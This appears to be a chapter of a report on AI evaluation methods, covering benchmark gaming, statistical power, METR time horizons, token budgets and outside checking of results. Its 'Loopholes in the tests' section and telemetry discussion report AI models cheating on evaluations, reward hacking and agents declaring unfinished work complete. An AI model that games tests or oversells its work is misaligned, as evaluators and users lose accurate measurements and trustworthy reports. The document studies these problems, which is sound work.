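GPT-5.5 goes from first place to last. Snorkel AI, which runs the benchmark, sells data to AI developers and benefits if they want harder tests, and the taste scores depend on what the benchmark's judge prefers. Even so, a company that wants code its staff can maintain would choose a different model from a company that only needs the program to run, so neither score alone measures *C* for both companies.

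### Loopholes in the tests

Models can also inflate their own scores during a test. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the tester built it. This includes reward hacking and finding an existing solution during the test. The definition applies whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood what the tester wanted, because the measurement is wrong either way.

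CAISI used a language model to search its old test records for such cases, and people checked every successful one. Successful cheating accounted for between 0.1% and 4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. These figures are lower bounds, since the search may have missed some cases. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. In these records, at least, cheating was too rare to explain most of a high score, though 4.8% is enough to change the order of two closely matched models.

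NIST also notes that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because a model that sticks to the intended task gets a lower score than one that exploits them. It cites an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who altered benchmarks to make honest solutions impossible. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. If the same pattern held on ordinary tests, target-specific gain would rise with capability. Scores would then be too high, but the ranking would be less distorted than if the gain were independent of capability. But models can usually succeed honestly on ordinary tests, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often they would cheat there.

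Testers can close the loopholes they know of, state the rules clearly and read the records of each run. NIST thinks cheating may become a bigger problem as models get better at finding new ways to do it.

### What a saturated benchmark can still show

When leading models all score close to 100%, testers usually replace the benchmark with a harder one. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that doing so throws away useful information. It studies CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent has to reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data. Researchers do this too, often as the first step in checking or extending a finding.

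Records of successful and failed runs showed that 15 of the benchmark's 45 tasks contained errors and that agents could solve 20 with a shortcut, such as reading a result already in the files instead of running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these faults. After repairs, removals and the addition of ten new tasks, the benchmark had 39 tasks. The best agent still solved all of them, and the next four tied at 97.4%, so shortcuts had not been the main reason for the high scores.

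The researchers then tested for target-specific gain more directly. They assembled 19 new tasks, mainly from engineering, physics and economics, whereas the original tasks came from computer science, medicine and social science. The 12 agents they tried scored between 84% and 100%. This suggests that the agents had learned to reproduce papers in general, not just those in the original fields. But the new tasks had the same format as the old ones, so the result doesn't rule out a gain from practising that format.

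Agents with similar accuracy also differed in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex matched one version of GPT-5.4 at 97.4% accuracy for about 60% less money. Accuracy itself depended heavily on the scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks with OpenAI's own scaffold and 51% with another. A developer that tunes its scaffold to a benchmark could therefore gain many points without changing the model. The agents also underestimated their success. In repeated runs they succeeded 93% of the time but on average gave themselves a 32% chance of having succeeded.

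Finally, Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomized test of whether the agents helped people. Five participants tried to reproduce results from 20 machine-learning and social-science papers. Each person attempted five papers with an agent running GPT-5.4 and five without any generative AI, and each paper was tried at least once with the agent and at least once without. Working without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit and none of the 25 with AI did.

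The agent finished 19 of its 25 sessions without help after the initial setup. In the other six, a person had to make suggestions, clarify the task or redirect it. A benchmark score near 100% coincided with large time savings, but people still had to supervise the agent.

All five participants helped write the study and knew when they had AI, so their expectations could have affected how hard they worked. The researchers also had no independent answer key, so they measured how fast people finished but not whether they were right. METR's first trial found a slowdown, but its programmers used older AI on code they knew well, whereas these participants worked on strangers' code. The two results are compatible, and no one could have predicted either from a benchmark score.

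### When developers know the format, the tasks or the metric

The four designs differ in what a developer gains from knowing the test. Some of the answers below rest on evidence, and others only on reasoning.

| Design | Developers know the format | Developers know the tasks | Developers know the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private held-out tasks | Practice on similar tasks raises scores (evidence) | Memorised answers raise scores (evidence) | Developers can publish the luckiest version, and models can exploit the scorer (evidence) |
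| Expert-graded work | Better presentation wins more comparisons (evidence) | Developers can buy expert solutions and train on them (reasoning) | Training against a model that imitates the graders helps, then misleads (evidence) |
| Uplift trials | Developers can practise the kind of work in the trial (reasoning) | The model can supply prepared answers to participants (reasoning) | Developers can favour whatever the trial counts, such as speed (reasoning) |
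| Telemetry | Training on old requests helps with similar new ones (reasoning) | Developers cannot know future requests exactly (reasoning) | Developers can change the product to improve the figure (reasoning) |

The best evidence on held-out sets concerns leaked tasks, and some testers would rather have no score than risk a leak. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's rules required it to retain the questions, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private set. The evidence on known formats comes mostly from short questions, so it may not apply to jobs like the clinic's.

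When experts do the grading, part of the gain from knowing the format is real. GPT-5, for example, stopped leaving black squares in its documents. Training against a model grader improved research plans, but too much of it made summaries worse. It is still unclear what happens when developers know the exact tasks. OpenAI could investigate by comparing models' scores on the 220 published GDPval tasks with their scores on the 1,100 unpublished ones, as testers with split benchmarks do.

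We can only reason about what we could still learn from an uplift trial's score once developers aim at it, because the trials by METR, Active Site and Los Alamos did not compare a model trained for the trial with one that was not. The choice of metric could matter a good deal. For example, METR's pilot counted only active human hours, so a developer could do well on it with an agent that works for a whole day without asking a question. Its users would spend fewer counted hours even if the job took longer to finish.

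Telemetry's tasks are the hardest for a developer to predict, but its metric is often the one the developer knows best, since the developer may have chosen it. If a model judges success partly from what the agent reports, an agent can raise its success rate by claiming more than it has done. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes judges that searched 8,600 real coding transcripts for such overselling, which includes declaring unfinished work complete. An auditor could run the same kind of search on a company's records and exclude the oversold tasks from the success rate.

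A tester can learn more by combining the designs, because they reward different kinds of preparation. In the score model, suppose four measurements reflect the same capability, each with its own independent gain of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.25. Capability explains 44% of the variance in any one measurement, but 1/(1 + 1.25/4), or 76%, of the variance in their average. This calculation is optimistic, since a developer that trains on thousands of office tasks may raise its results on all four at once, and averaging does not remove any part of the gain that the measurements share.

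## Sample size, statistical power and cost

In a benchmark of a thousand puzzles, lucky and unlucky tasks mostly cancel out, so the score has little noise. A tester who uses jobs like the clinic's may be able to afford only ten or twenty of them, a number that Open Philanthropy's 2023 call allowed. With so few tasks, noise can easily exceed the difference between two leading models' scores.

### What twenty tasks can show

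If a model succeeds on a share *p* of *n* tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of the work of interest, the standard error of its success rate is

√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* )

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For ten successes in 20 tasks the standard error is 11.2 points, so the interval is 22 points either way, from 28% to 72%. The clinic's manager might never hire a freelancer who succeeds 28% of the time, but would probably consider one who succeeds 72% of the time.

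The standard error formula doesn't work when a model fails every task, because it gives zero. A model with a true success rate *p* fails 20 independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 14%. A model that scores zero on 20 tasks may therefore still be able to do about one in seven such tasks.

As a rule of thumb, when something never happens in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so demonstrating high reliability takes many trials. METR (2026) estimates in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that measuring the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. Even if a model completed all 300, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be well below 1%, because if 2% were broken, every model would look less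 than 99% reliable.

Comparing two models takes more tasks than most people expect. The power of a study is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, each model needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

tasks if the two samples are independent. To tell a 50% success rate from a 60% one, this comes to 384, and a slightly different version of the test gives 388, so the answer is about 390 tasks per model. Halving the difference to five points raises the number to about 1,560. Large differences are much easier to detect, and 20 tasks per model are enough to tell a success rate of 20% from one of 70%.

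If each of the 390 tasks takes a person 40 hours, and the tester pays one person $300 an hour to attempt it, the human baselines cost

390 × 40 × $300 ≈ $4.7 million

METR has reported paying $200 to $350 an hour, which would put the total between $3.1 million and $5.5 million. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's minimum as $50 an hour, which would reduce the total to $780,000. But Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, because they would have to quit their jobs.

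Failed human attempts add to the cost of baselines. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original time-horizon study, reports that skilled professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. If half of all 40-hour attempts failed after a full week, getting one successful baseline for each task would cost over $9 million in total. A tester who only wants to compare success rates doesn't need timed baselines, but somebody still has to confirm that the tasks are possible.

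METR's *Progress Report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. A single comparison of two models on week-long tasks would cost nearly that much.

### Getting more from each task

The cheapest improvement is to give both models the same tasks. If the models get separate sets, one may get easier tasks, and the tester needs 780 tasks in all. With shared tasks, an unusually hard task lowers both scores, so it has little effect on the difference between them. If the correlation between the two models' results is 0.5, about 190 shared tasks give the same 80% power, and the baselines cost $2.3 million. METR is more cautious about its own data and describes the error bars for comparisons between models as only "a bit smaller".

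Partial credit can also reduce the number of tasks a tester needs. Pass-or-fail results at a success rate near 50% have a standard deviation of 50 points. If partial scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the tester needs only 36% as many tasks for the same precision. For example, a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, so a tester can distinguish a model that completes 25 of them from one that completes five, although both fail the task. However, partial credit changes what the score means, since average progress through a job is different from the share of jobs finished. Kwa and colleagues instead used a threshold to turn partial scores into successes and failures, which lost some information but kept the time horizon easy to interpret.

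Repeated runs are tempting because they need no new tasks, but they soon stop helping. If *r* is the correlation between two runs on the same task, the variance of a success rate from *n* tasks with *m* runs each is

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* ] × [ *r* + (1 − *r*)/*m* ]

More runs per task reduce only the uncertainty from variation between runs of the same task. Near its time horizon, GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks, which suggests an *r* of about two thirds if it succeeded half the time on those. With 20 such tasks, going from one run each to six would narrow the interval from ±22 percentage points to ±19, and a million runs each would still leave it at ±18.

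Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that, across METR's data, a model's repeated runs on a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. METR's usual six runs per task still help show whether a model is reliable or occasionally lucky, which a single run cannot show.

A tester can also choose tasks near the model's level. In the logistic model behind the time horizon, the information a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of success, so one task with a 50% chance gives about as much information as five with a 95% chance. But the tester has to guess the right level in advance, and models soon improve beyond it. METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage within a year or two, and acknowledges that this could introduce selection bias. Tasks chosen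 this way locate a model on a scale of difficulty, but they don't show what share of a profession's work it can do, which requires representative tasks.

### Tasks that come in clusters

The calculations so far treat every task as a separate piece of evidence. In practice, testers often take several tasks from one software project or one client, and a model that has trouble with the project's unusual layout may fail all of them. With *m* tasks per project and a correlation *r* between results on the same project, *n* tasks are worth only

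*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *r*)

independent ones. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 projects. If the projects were equal in size and *r* were only 0.1, the 500 problems would be worth about 99. Adding more problems from the same projects would help very little, and no number of them would be worth more than 120.

METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

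The precision of an uplift trial also depends on the number of people, not only the number of tasks. METR's first trial had 246 tasks but only 16 programmers. If AI's true effect varies between programmers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over 16 programmers has a standard error of at least five points, however many tasks each one does. A tester with money for another hundred tasks would learn more by giving them to new programmers than to the same 16.

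### From successes to a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses tasks of very different lengths, from seconds to about 30 hours, so that every model finds some easy and some hard. For each model, a computer chooses the logistic curve that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. The curve's slope, *b*, determines how quickly success falls off with length, and so gives the horizon at other levels of reliability. With natural logarithms and a 50% horizon of *h*, the 80% horizon is

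*h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*)

If *b* is 0.86, this is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found.

To calculate the error bars, the computer draws task families at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task. It fits a new curve to the resampled data and repeats the process thousands of times. The error bars span the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

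For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is so high because only 19 of the tasks were longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved most of those at least sometimes. Many of the random draws therefore contain hardly any failures on long tasks, and without such failures the estimated horizon can be very long. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20. METR now warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that set of tasks, and has since built a set with longer ones.

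A few results for tasks of middling length can also have a large effect on the estimated horizon. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours long, which lowered the whole curve.

### What the reanalyses changed

Several people re-estimated METR's time horizons in 2026 to see how much the estimates depended on METR's choices. METR (2026) published one of these studies, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, after correcting a mistake that had inflated some recent horizons by up to a quarter.

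When the study's author, Alexander Barry, altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this was better than its real performance. A logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a one-minute task, so even a few such failures force the fit towards a shallower slope. With few long tasks to constrain it, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a much longer task length. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon to over two hours.

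Other curves that fit the data about as well reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the set, made little difference for most models but reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that reduction came from five public tasks on machine-learning research. Contamination could explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also good at other machine-learning research tasks. Barry suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

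The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human time and relies on an expert's estimate. The longest recorded times are probably the most exaggerated, just as the top score among many equally good models is probably a lucky one. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but Barry considers the correction very uncertain.

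Accounting for people's failed attempts has the opposite effect, raising horizons by 28% to 47% according to *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). METR times only the successful attempts, although a failed attempt of six hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. METR leaves out the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

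A time horizon also depends on who is timed doing the tasks. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A horizon of ten hours in contractors' time could therefore be one hour in maintainers' time.

The rate of progress is much more certain than any single horizon. If every human completion time is 40% too long, every horizon is also 40% too long, but horizons still double in the same number of months. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A percentage error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. METR might have made such an error if stronger programmers attempted the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

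Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis is another reason to trust the overall pattern. They estimated each model's ability from all its results, without converting that ability into human time. After rescaling, their estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). The chart therefore seems to rank models well, even though "12 hours" is a poor guide to which jobs Opus 4.6 can do.

### How much computing the model may use

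A model's score also depends on how long the tester lets it work. Testers usually limit the number of tokens it may process on each task, which keeps costs down. The limit made little difference to older models, which tended to get stuck early. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, worked with the security firm Irregular and found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

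AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how the token limit affects time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, at a success rate of 80%. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated horizon of the best models from roughly two hours to 14. This sevenfold increase, with no change to the models, is larger than most of the statistical corrections to METR's figures.

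A token limit affects results most on long tasks, because models need more tokens for them. AISI estimates that models need about five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long. No model it tested could finish "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A model that fails a task like that may have failed only because it ran out of tokens.

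Unlike a constant error in human times, a fixed token limit also affects the apparent speed of progress. Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones, so over the past year the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget, they would double about every three months with the larger one.

More computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI recommends that testers plot performance against computation in their reports and check whether the curve has levelled off.

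A high token limit can be expensive. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, 1,000 runs that used their full allowance would cost $12,500 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run and $250,000 with a limit of 50 million. A high limit can also make a test too easy to be informative. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the 2.5-million-token limit, the latest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate their time horizons. Only six of its tasks took eight hours or more.

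### What the four designs cost

Testers rarely publish their full budgets, but the hours, wages and sample sizes they report are enough for rough estimates. These estimates exclude computing costs and pay for the staff who design and run the studies.

| Design and example | Estimated cost of human work | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Private held-out tasks: METR's original set | $760,000 for 2,529 hours of human attempts at $300 an hour | Horizons uncertain by about a factor of two either way |
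| Expert-graded work: GDPval's 220 published tasks | $79,000 for the professionals' work, then $170,000 of grading per model | 2 to 7 points either way on a win rate |
| Uplift trial: METR's first | Up to $74,000 in pay, if each of the 246 tasks took two hours | 37 points between the ends of the interval |
| Telemetry: a hypothetical audit of 800 sessions | $69,000 at GDPval's grading cost | Up to 5 points on each of the judge's two error rates, plus selection effects |

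METR can reuse the held-out set, so the average cost per model falls with each model tested, although the set looks the most expensive at first. Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models on theirs, which works out at about $58,000 per model. Testing a new model still takes METR one to two weeks, partly because software breaks and people have to check suspicious runs. For GDPval, most of the cost recurs with each model because experts have to grade new work. The range for GDPval's uncertainty depends on how independent the nine comparisons per task are.

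Each uplift trial has to start from scratch, and when success is rare, it is hard to recruit enough participants. In the Active Site trial, about 6% of novices completed the core laboratory tasks. To detect a doubling to 12% with 80% power, the trial would have needed about 350 people in each group, but it had only 76 and 77, who took part for eight weeks. A trial with a continuous outcome, such as how fast a script runs, needs fewer people. METR asked for only eight hours of active work from each participant in its November pilot, which would cost $1,200 per person at the $150 an hour it paid in its first trial.

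With telemetry, the company has already paid for the data, so an extra million sessions costs little beyond the computing to analyse them. Money is better spent on auditing the model that judges success than on analysing more sessions.

### When one success is enough

These sample sizes are for estimating a rate or comparing two rates. Some decisions depend instead on whether a model can do a task at all. If a government's plans assume that no AI system can take over a company's network without help, a single genuine success disproves that assumption.

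AISI uses simulated networks to test whether a model that starts with access to a small, undefended network can complete an attack. In spring 2026, a new version of Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%, but they are strong evidence against a rate of 1%. That result is about 2,400 times as likely if the true rate is 30% as if it is 1%, so by Bayes' rule the odds of 30% against 1% should rise by the same factor. The exact rate also matters less if an attacker can try repeatedly. Even at 7%, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about half the time.

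Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2023 call for benchmarks and now works at METR, changed her forecast on similar grounds. In January 2026 she predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised that forecast to over 100 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, which impressed her more than its estimated 12-hour time horizon, a figure she did not take literally.

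A success counts only if the model achieved it without cheating. CAISI found successful cheating in up to 4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark. At that rate, ten runs would include at least one false success 39% of the time. Somebody therefore has to read the record of each successful run, which is feasible when only three runs succeed.

Failures in a small sample are much less informative. A model that fails ten times out of ten may still have a true success rate of 26%, and it may have failed only because its token budget was too small. When AISI tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview before its release, "Cooling Tower" was still unsolved. The later version, with the same name, solved it.

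## Whether outsiders can check the result

When a model completes a task for the first time, somebody has to check that the success was genuine. Usually only the tester can, because the precautions that keep a measure from becoming a training target also hide it from critics. Outsiders can't spot a mistake in a secret answer key, and a company can't simply publish usage logs full of other people's private work.

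### Four ways to check a result

Suppose a tester reports that a model replaced the appointment systems of 14 clinics out of 20. A critic could give the same model the same 20 jobs again, to see whether the first result was lucky and whether the tester had described the setup correctly. She could have other people grade the 20 finished systems, which would expose a lenient grader or a faulty scoring program. If she had only the table of results, she could redo the statistics, for instance leaving out five clinics that belong to one chain. Or she could repeat the study with 20 other clinics.

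Repeating the study costs the most, but it is the best way to tell whether the model was prepared for those particular clinics. A model trained on the 20 jobs will do well on them every time, so rerunning the test won't reveal the training, and reanalysing the same scores won't show why they are high. Regrading can catch a model that exploited the scoring program, but not one that had practised the jobs.

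Regrading can still change a result a great deal. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles an airline's customers and has to follow a written policy. The study used logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent was given and what it did, from 13 leading models. It found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer was inconsistent with the policy. Without those 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that a model could be expected to complete five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

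Those averages imply that models managed this on only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks. The researchers started with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they might have thrown out some fair but difficult ones. But they checked each task by hand, and another group had independently found many of the same problems.

Regrading can also introduce errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a case in which new grading code scored saved runs from τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark. Airline scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points, and some telecom scores fell by as much as 82 points, although the agents' behaviour was the same. The new code had applied different criteria or rebuilt the simulated environment without the customer's tools. A critic who regrades old runs should therefore first check that her code gives the expected result on runs that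 nobody disputes.

### Which checks each design allows

| Design | Rerun the test | Regrade the outputs | Reanalyse the data | Repeat with new tasks or people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private held-out tasks | Only the tester and anyone it trusts with the tasks | Only people with the tasks and the outputs | Yes, if the tester publishes a result for each task | Yes, but someone has to write comparable tasks |
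| Expert-graded work | Yes, for published tasks | Yes, if the tester shares the finished work | Yes, if the tester publishes the grades | Yes, with new tasks and graders |
| Uplift trials | No, because participants already know the tasks | Partly, from saved work and recordings | Yes, from anonymised data | Yes, but the models may have changed |
| Telemetry | Only the company | Only the company and people it lets in | Usually only from totals and averages | Only with other records, such as public code |

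Reanalysis is the easiest check to allow while keeping tasks secret, because a table can give the result for "task 117" without describing the task. William Fithian and ErnestScribbler could recalculate METR's time horizons in this way. Most benchmarks publish only overall scores, but *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) recommends that every leaderboard publish a file with a row for each agent and task. This requires no extra testing because the tester already has the data.

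Private tests are harder for outsiders to rerun. After the FrontierMath dispute, for example, the public had to rely on Epoch AI to test OpenAI's models on the problems OpenAI did not have.

Uplift trials have a good record on reanalysis. An economist reran the statistical analysis of METR's first trial, according to METR (2025), and the blogger TFD analysed the data from the second. But anonymising such data is difficult when 16 programmers work on well-known open-source projects. Anyone could match exact dates and project names to the public history of the code and identify the slowest participant. Removing those details protects participants but prevents some analyses, such as checking whether AI helped less on older projects.

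Critics often have only a single published figure from a developer's telemetry. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR applied standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He had to assume that a line of code was as good and as concise as before, which an outsider can't check. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with him. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's reports on its own researchers either, because nobody outside the company can regrade the sessions.

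### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

One way around this is to give outsiders access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. The METR staff held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

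*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models but neither asked for nor received access to the models. METR could therefore reanalyse Anthropic's measurements but not rerun them.

The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared the index's rate of increase since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. In its 5 November report, METR estimated that the recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic's models had improved as much in a year as they previously would have in about 23 months.

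The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the effect of METR's choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A year's progress might therefore have equalled 13 to 35 months at the earlier rate, a range much wider than the interval.

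When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a correction and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In that case 1.9 may be closer to the truth than 1.4, because training for the tests has distorted the other developers' scores.

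Tuning can explain the gap only if its effect on the scores changed over time or differed between the models METR compared. Reanalyzing the same benchmarks can't settle whether it did. METR would have to repeat the measurement on new tasks that none of the developers had prepared for.

METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more open-ended work.

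### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help its competitors make faster progress. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and state whether its findings depended on that material. The report included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

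Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

That judgement deserves some weight because METR has criticised Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

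METR also found a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports that the public could not have seen. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

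The strongest reason for caution is that the redacted evidence was ambiguous. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Readers therefore have to trust METR to have interpreted the evidence correctly as well as reported it honestly, and its own team was not unanimous on the interpretation. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information, so it had some control over what METR saw as well as what METR published.

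How much outside checking matters depends on how likely a reader thinks METR is to reach its conclusion by mistake. As an invented example, suppose a reader starts with even odds that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, and thinks METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the report should raise the reader's probability from 50% to 73%. If independent experts could examine the evidence and reduce the risk of a false report to 5%, the probability would rise to 94%. Such a reader could reasonably take the report seriously and still want the evidence.

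Other people's estimates already depend on METR's conclusion. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses it to estimate that AI may have sped up the labour of Anthropic's researchers by a factor of about ten. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project and did not see the unredacted report. In her simple model, algorithms and model design must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress, and the speed-up in labour is the square of that, or four to nine times. She then raised that estimate because new ideas get harder to find. Squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure, and readers can't check the redacted evidence behind that figure.

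Cotra herself had argued for more openness six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's report and form their own views. She said publishing the evidence would also help them judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one. She accepts that evaluators can't publish everything, and notes that METR withheld its prompts and code from an earlier investigation.

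### Working inside the company

Since October, Anthropic has given METR more access. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff have company hardware and office space and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analyses, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic wants evaluators with the necessary expertise and no shares in the company.

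One argument for such access is timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company's staff may have been using it for some time. Outside testers also can't see the company's procedures, so they can't check, for example, whether its monitoring covers every place a model is running.

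OpenAI has been more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot that followed as much narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations and sets rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and the work they will do but thinks Altman's promise has not been met.

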